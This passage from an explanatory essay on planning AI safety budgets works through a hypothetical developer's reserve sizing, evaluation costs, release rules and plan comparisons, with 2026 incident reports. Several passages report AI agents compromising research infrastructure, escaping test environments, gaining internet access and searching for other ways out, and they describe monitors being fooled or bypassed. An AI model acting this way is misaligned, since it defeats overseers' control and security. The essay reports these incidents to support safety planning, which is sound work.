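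Better information is a weaker reason to wait in this model. Gan tried 13 versions of how safety research might work and chose a constant division of compute before knowing which was true. In the ten versions where safety work did not also advance capability, choosing without knowing added at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. In the other three, it could add up to 5.9 points at the baseline budget. All these figures are for a fixed cost to customers. Information about effectiveness was worth much more to Calder because Calder's total budget depended on that information.

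### What a jump would change

Progress in Gan's model is smooth, so safety knowledge (*S*) has time to grow between one level of ability and the next. A jump removes some of that time. If more capable models arrive six months early and safety knowledge grows at the baseline rate, *S* is 0.52 lower when they arrive. Each later level of ability is then about 1.7 times (e^0.52) as dangerous per month as it would have been without the jump. The developer skips some months of exposure at the levels in between, though, which partly offsets the increase.

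Suppose a developer gives safety 20% of its compute for six months and 5% for the other twelve, and learns 1.5 times as fast during the six intensive months. Without a jump, *S* reaches 1.81 whether those months come at the start or the end. But if a jump makes the final models arrive in the twelfth month, *S* is 1.29 under the early plan and only 1.03 under the late one, which leaves the hazard 30% higher under the late plan.

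The advantage shrinks if the jump comes from a new method that makes old research obsolete. If half of the accumulated knowledge loses its value, the hazard under the late plan is only 14% higher. Under that plan, the developer also still has the intensive six months ahead and can devote them to the new kind of model. The possibility of a jump therefore strengthens the case for early work that stays useful with unfamiliar models, such as isolating research computers from the internet. It also gives the developer a reason to keep some capacity uncommitted.

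### How much to hold in reserve

The standard rule for sizing a reserve comes from the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers waste money, but running out loses sales.

For a safety reserve, let the idle cost be what the planner loses by holding a unit it turns out not to need. The shortage cost is how much worse off the planner is when it needs a unit it did not hold. Adding another unit is worthwhile as long as

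chance of needing it × shortage cost > chance of not needing it × idle cost

The planner should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens when

chance of needing no more than the reserve = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + idle cost)

Calder has a 20.6% chance of at least one jump in a year, and so a 79.4% chance of not needing even the first unit. That unit is therefore worth holding only if the shortage cost is more than about 3.9 times the idle cost (0.794/0.206). At Calder's original estimate of 9.5% a year, the shortage cost would have to be more than about 9.5 times the idle cost.

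To size the whole reserve, Calder also has to estimate how much it would need after a jump. Suppose it is equally likely to need 10, 20, 30 or 40 units, where one unit is $1 million of work.

| Shortage cost compared with idle cost | Best reserve (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Less than 3.9 times | None |
| 3.9 to 5.5 times | 10 units |
| 5.5 to 8.7 times | 20 units |
| 8.7 to 18.4 times | 30 units |
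| More than 18.4 times | 40 units |

Calder should keep a separate, smaller reserve for checking whether an alarm is real. At the error rates Calder assumed for its detection method, an alarm will go off in about 49% of years. Because alarms would be that frequent, capacity for retesting models is worth holding if being one unit short is even slightly worse than having one unit sit idle.

### What a planner can keep in reserve

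Computing power is the easiest resource to reserve because Calder can meanwhile use it for research that staff can interrupt at short notice. If that research is worth 70% as much as ordinary work, the idle cost of $1 million of compute is only $0.3 million, and the reserve is worth holding once the shortage cost exceeds about $1.2 million.

Buying compute after an alarm may be too slow. Gan notes that Anthropic obtains most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance. The company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" shared between research, customers and internal use. A developer like this can create a reserve by agreeing in advance which work will stop first to free compute after an alarm.

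Planners can also sign contracts with outside testers in advance, setting the price, confidentiality terms and response time. Experts in biology or national security may need clearance to see sensitive results, so the planner should arrange the clearance early and have them practise on an existing model. The same experts may be on call for several developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) reported that every major AI lab had recently disclosed cyber incidents, so a shared team could have received many requests at once. Calder should therefore pay some of its experts for guaranteed time.

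It takes time to produce research results and build a working security system, and staff need months of operating a safeguard to become familiar with it. The early part of the budget has to pay for all three.

### Writing release rules in advance

After an alarm, the cost of holding back a model is immediate and easy to measure, while the danger is uncertain. Most of Calder's alarms would be false, so anyone who wanted to release the model could reasonably argue for ignoring one. A rule written before the alarm makes it harder to decide each case in favour of whoever stands to lose the most money. It also saves time, because staff already know who can stop a training run and which work may continue.

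Calder's rule could let only the testing team use a model that reaches the alarm level until a deep evaluation is complete. The head of safety could pause training without anyone else's approval. The rule also needs a condition for resuming, such as requiring that outsiders have successfully tested the containment system and that every known way out has been fixed. Axios quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner making a similar point, that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than impose a fixed delay.

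Written rules can still be weak. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Rules also become outdated. Axios notes that most of the framework OpenAI was using in August 2026 dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Calder should review its rules on a regular schedule so it does not have to rewrite them during an emergency.

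### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. It later gave the model to partners that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

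Anthropic already had tests that showed the jump in cyber ability, and because it had not released the model, it could still control who used it. But the restriction on access was voluntary, so Anthropic had to improvise the rule. It had never before published a full safety report on a model without making that model generally available, and nothing obliged it to make the same decision under more commercial pressure.

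The 24-hour review did not delay the model much, but it could not replace longer preparation. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions, and that using the model had revealed problems in the company's safety processes. A developer that expects jumps could design such a review in advance and rehearse it on a weaker model.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

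OpenAI's written framework committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" threshold, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When OpenAI could not rule out on 7 August that Astra had reached this threshold, it slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

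But the emergency had begun earlier, with different models. Help Net Security reported that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The July attack on Hugging Face also involved models that had escaped from a test environment. A rule based on Astra's test score could not have covered that attack, because Astra played no part in it.

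Many of the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and now extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave its stronger models access to tools. It also more strictly isolated programs that run code written by models. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The two-week pause and the hold on its largest planned run gave OpenAI time to do some of this work, but it mainly lacked secure systems and engineering time, which spare computing power alone would not have provided.

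Despite the new defences, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, after the AI agents had searched for other ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had also found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes.

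OpenAI has since prepared more of its response in advance. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, describes a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing the framework for this.

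A developer can still need the authority to stop after years of preparation. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, but Axios notes that the company's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, after staff accidentally connected them to the internet.

A developer that pauses alone can also lose its lead. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide thresholds, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Under its proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

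## A worked budget, with real costs

Calder has a budget of $150 million, a testing schedule and a rule for its reserve, but most of the prices behind them are invented. Published costs give a better idea of what the money would buy.

### What testing costs

The best-documented costs are for agent benchmarks, which test how well an AI system completes many-step tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collected these costs in April 2026.

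| Evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions), one agent | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench (75 machine-learning competitions), one agent | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers), one agent | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard with every run repeated eight times | About $320,000 |

Repeating a test is expensive, but a single run can overstate how reliable an agent is. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

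Frontier models cost far more to test than typical ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that running one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of about $800. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because testing it would have cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running a recent frontier model once through a software benchmark at several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and a developer may need dozens of these runs while building a model.

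Spending more does not guarantee a better score. On the web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and tools scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. Better engineering can also save money. Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of running the model that designed the experiments to about a fifth, with no effect on its performance, by changing their software to reuse text the model had already processed.

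Testers can shrink a question-and-answer benchmark by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best general method keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of past attempts completed, which shrinks the benchmark by a factor of just 2 to 3.5. Even this reduction is risky for safety planning, because it discards the tasks that models almost always fail, which are the ones most likely to give early warning of a jump in capabilities.

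Comparisons with people cost much more. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts cost an average of $9,123 per attempt, including a salary of $119 an hour, while the best model cost $282 per attempt. The experts made two or more attempts at each of the eight problems, which cost at least $146,000 in total, while the best model's 42 runs cost about $12,000. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, used more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours. At $119 an hour, their time would have cost about $300,000.

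Realistic cyber tests need unpublished software flaws, because a model may have read about published ones. One evaluator told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

Long experiments with people are the hardest evaluations to buy at short notice. METR (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks, some with AI and others with only the internet. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in the trial, AI did not substantially increase the share of novices who completed the complex procedures, though it helped them modestly in other ways. The trial therefore corrected an impression left by the cheaper test.

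*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by the research organisation GovAI, says the main obstacle to running more such randomised controlled trials (RCTs) is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can manage operations. It recommends a trial every six months, run separately from companies' release schedules because rigorous studies take too long to fit into them.

### What institutions and developers spend

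In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of three workstreams in 2026, or $15 million in all. The full cost of the work is higher because AI companies let METR use their models for free. By June 2026, METR had published a risk assessment based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes.

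Government budgets vary widely. The UK started the taskforce that became AISI with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Progress wants the center to get $84 million a year, more than eight times that amount.

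Developers publish much less about their safety spending. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, based on staff labeling the work as best they could. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter, and that 73% of this did not go to serving paying customers. If all of that 73% had gone to research, a 6% share for safety would be about $240 million for the quarter, though the true figure is probably lower. Even a fourth of that, $60 million every three months, would exceed Calder's whole safety budget.

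Publications are a weaker guide to spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used paper titles to estimate the share of labs' published research that was about safety, and found a clear decline at Anthropic. It notes that the amount of safety work may not have fallen, since other parts of the company may have started publishing more.

### The 20% pledge and the one-third proposal

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share.

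The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of its original compute is only 2.5% of the total three years later.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A fixed share is easy to remember, and the amount grows with the company. It would also apply to a company that ignores harm to others and might otherwise spend nothing, as in Calder's earlier calculation.

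But a share of the research budget doesn't measure how much safety the money buys. If Calder spent $1.5 billion on research and development, a third would be $500 million. In the earlier budget formula, with a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss, the best budget never exceeded $368 million, however effective safety work was. To justify spending $500 million, Calder would need to expect a bigger danger, or benefits beyond avoiding that loss. A required share also gives companies an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety.

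Gan notes that the White House accord of September 2026 covers monitoring, internal controls and independent audits but sets no amount of compute for safety research. Anthropic plans its compute as a single total rather than by workload, so before checking any such amount, an auditor would need a reliable way to separate safety work from everything else.

### Dividing $150 million

This is Calder's draft for the coming year. The amounts are illustrative.

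| Line of spending | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Screening tests | $9 million | Building harder tests and checking unfinished models |
| Deep evaluations | $12 million | Regular rounds in five risk areas, including the screening that precedes them |
| Safeguards | $60 million | Nine months of building and three months of operation |
| Safety research | $36 million | Researchers and compute |
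| Reserve | $33 million | Responding to a jump and checking alarms |

**Screening tests.** Calder spends two-thirds of the $9 million on building tests. At Jaffe and Sherburn's prices, a research problem that takes 30 hours to design and two expert attempts to calibrate costs about $22,000, so $6 million would buy about 275 of them. The same money would buy only 60 unpublished software flaws at the top price, so Calder should use those only for questions it cannot answer with older flaws.

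The other $3 million pays for running the tests. At $10 an attempt, it covers 300 attempts at each of 40 kinds of task in each of five risk areas, five times a year. Long tasks would use up the money much faster. At $282 an attempt, 300 attempts at one kind of task would cost about $85,000.

**Deep evaluations.** Calder plans a round every 2.5 months in each of five risk areas, or 24 rounds a year. At the earlier average of $0.5 million each, they cost $12 million. If Calder spent the $2 million for one full deep evaluation on a trial with 153 people, it would have about $13,000 per participant for pay, laboratory space and supervision.

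**Safeguards.** This is the largest line because safeguards take nine months to build and nothing else in the budget can replace them if they are late. Calder sets aside $45 million to build them and $15 million to run them for the last three months of the year, at the $5 million a month it assumed earlier. That running cost could be too low. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running models, as at OpenAI, $5 million a month would cover monitoring for only $25 million of computation and leave nothing for vetting users or securing buildings.

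**Safety research.** The $36 million would cover 60 researchers at $400,000 each and $12 million of compute. This amount is harder to justify than the others because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces danger. Calder schedules more of the compute early in the year so that the results can protect more of its models.

AI may make some of this research much cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project in which nine AI agents worked for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But Anthropic gave the agents a problem with a measurable goal. Calder shouldn't assume that $36 million would buy 2,000 equally useful results, because people still have to choose good problems and check the answers.

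**Reserve.** Of the $33 million, $30 million is for responding to a jump. Under the earlier rule, this is the right size if being a dollar short costs roughly 9 to 18 times as much as leaving a dollar idle. The other $3 million is for checking alarms, enough for one deep evaluation and ten extra rounds of screening. Calder keeps this money separate so that checking a false alarm doesn't use up the funds for responding to a real jump later.

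### Comparing three plans

The $57 million for tests and research stays the same in all three of the plans that Calder considers. The plans differ in how they use the remaining $93 million:

- **Steady:** Calder spends it evenly over the year on the safeguards that the current trend requires, and holds nothing back.
- **With reserve:** Calder follows the draft above, with $60 million for safeguards and $33 million in reserve.
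- **Early safeguards:** Calder spends most of it in the first half of the year on protection for models well ahead of the trend.

The table gives Calder's losses in millions of dollars. These invented figures include wasted work, delayed products and harm to its business. Calder puts the chance of smooth progress at 60%, of a doubled pace at 20%, and of a jump at 20% (rounded down from 20.6%).

| Plan | Smooth progress | Doubled pace | Jump | Expected loss | Largest regret |
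|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 80 | 300 | 88 | 200 |
| With reserve | 30 | 60 | 150 | 60 | 50 |
| Early safeguards | 50 | 55 | 100 | 61 | 30 |

The expected loss is the average over the three futures, weighted by their chances. For the plan with a reserve, it is

0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 150 = 60

By this measure, the reserve plan is best by $1 million.

A plan's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any plan would have in the same future. If a jump comes, the steady plan loses 300 and early safeguards lose 100, so the steady plan's regret is 200. Under the minimax regret rule, you choose the plan whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. Here that plan is early safeguards, with a largest regret of 30.

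The two rules disagree because only the first weights outcomes by their probabilities. Compared with the reserve plan, early safeguards cost $20 million more under smooth progress, save $5 million if the pace doubles and save $50 million after a jump. Weighted by probability, the extra cost is $12 million and the savings are $11 million, so the first rule favors the reserve plan by $1 million. The regret rule favors early safeguards because their largest regret is $30 million, under smooth progress, while the reserve plan's is $50 million, after a jump.

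Minimax regret is useful when nobody trusts the probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which futures the planner lists. Suppose Calder adds a future in which progress stalls, with losses of 10, 20 and 80 for the three plans in the same order. The largest regret for early safeguards then rises to 70, and Calder would switch to the reserve plan under this rule, even if a stall is extremely unlikely.

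A plan with a small regret can also be unsafe. When Gan used the rule to divide a developer's compute, the chosen division left a 99% chance of catastrophe in one case, where the danger continued after the period the model covers. The regret of that division can be small because the alternatives are nearly as bad.

### When the best plan changes

Calder can check how much the choice depends on its estimate of the chance of a jump. If the chance of a doubled pace stays at 20% and the chance of a jump is *p*, the expected losses in millions are

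steady: 32 + 280*p*

with reserve: 36 + 120*p*

early safeguards: 51 + 50*p*

The steady plan is best if the chance of a jump is below 2.5%, the reserve plan is best between 2.5% and about 21%, and early safeguards are best above that. Even at Calder's original estimate of 9.5%, which was based mostly on older technologies, the reserve plan is best.

Calder's current estimate of 20.6% is almost exactly at the upper switching point. If another jump came in the next year, Calder's updating method would raise the estimate to about 25%, and early safeguards would be the better choice. If no jump came, the estimate would fall to about 19%, and the reserve would be better.

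A difference of $1 million is much smaller than the likely errors in these figures, so Calder should treat the two plans as tied and consider what the table leaves out. The table includes only Calder's own losses. If harm to other people doubled every loss in the jump column, the expected losses would be $90 million for the reserve plan and $81 million for early safeguards. Calder could reasonably keep the draft budget but build the safeguards with the longest lead times first, which would give it some of the benefit of the early plan.

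### What to find out before moving money

Better information is worth paying for only if it could change the plan. If Calder knew which of the three futures was coming, it could choose the best plan for that future, and its expected loss would fall from $60 million to $43 million. That knowledge would therefore be worth $17 million.

Most of that value comes from knowing about jumps. If Calder knew only whether a jump was coming, it would choose early safeguards before a jump and the steady plan otherwise. This would reduce its expected loss by $12 million, to $48 million. Knowing only whether the pace would double would be worth $1 million, because the reserve plan already does nearly as well as early safeguards if the pace doubles. No study can predict a jump with certainty, but the comparison suggests Calder should spend more on leading indicators than on refining its estimate of the trend.

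If the reserve plan's loss after a jump were above $155 million, rather than the assumed $150 million, early safeguards would have the lower expected loss. Calder can investigate this cheaply by rehearsing an alarm, with staff trying to free the compute, call in the outside experts and switch on the emergency controls. If the rehearsal took much longer than planned, the reserve would be worth less than Calder had assumed.

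The cost of early safeguards under smooth progress is just as important. If Calder could reduce it from $50 million to below about $48 million, the early plan would be the better choice. Engineers could look for safeguards that cost little while switched off, or that would also be useful on today's models.

Before settling these details, Calder should study how effective its safety spending is. In the earlier example, knowing this was worth up to $38 million, more than knowing for certain which future was coming, because it could change the size of the whole budget.

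It should also find out which safety projects would make its models more capable. In one of Gan's comparisons, knowing whether safety work had this side effect cut the largest regret from 5.9 percentage points of risk to zero, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive didn't reduce it at all. Gan's regulator can adjust its plan if safety work speeds up progress, but a planner with fixed dates might reach the danger threshold sooner because of its own research.

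### How to recognise a bad budget

A reviewer can start by checking that the budget includes money to replace tests. A budget that only pays for running last year's tests will soon produce reassuring results that mean very little. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says that METR's newly expanded set of long tasks was already nearly saturated. A separate trial of AI's effect on programmers had become unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up.

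The test reports can also show that a budget was too small. If a model's score was still rising when the money ran out, OpenAI recommends describing the score as the result for that budget rather than as the limit of the model's ability. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate may not deter an attacker who can afford many attempts.

A budget can have the right total but fund safeguards too late. The reviewer should check that each safeguard will work by the time a model might need it, including models that only staff will use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. A budget that schedules most of its tests just before release would miss dangers that arise during training or internal use.

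The reserve may be in the budget but unusable, for example because its compute is already promised to a product team or the outside experts have no clearance to see the results. A reviewer can ask for the name of the person who can release the money and the date of the last rehearsal.

A safety budget stated as a percentage needs a clear denominator. A promise of 20% could mean 20% of research compute, of all compute, or of the compute a company owned three years ago. The reviewer should ask for the amount in dollars or chip-hours, the period it covers, and the rule for deciding what counts as safety work.

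Finally, the reviewer can raise the chance of a jump from 5% to 30% and ask what the planner would do differently. Calder would switch from the reserve plan to early safeguards. If a planner would spend the same money on the same dates at either figure, the forecast probably didn't influence the budget.
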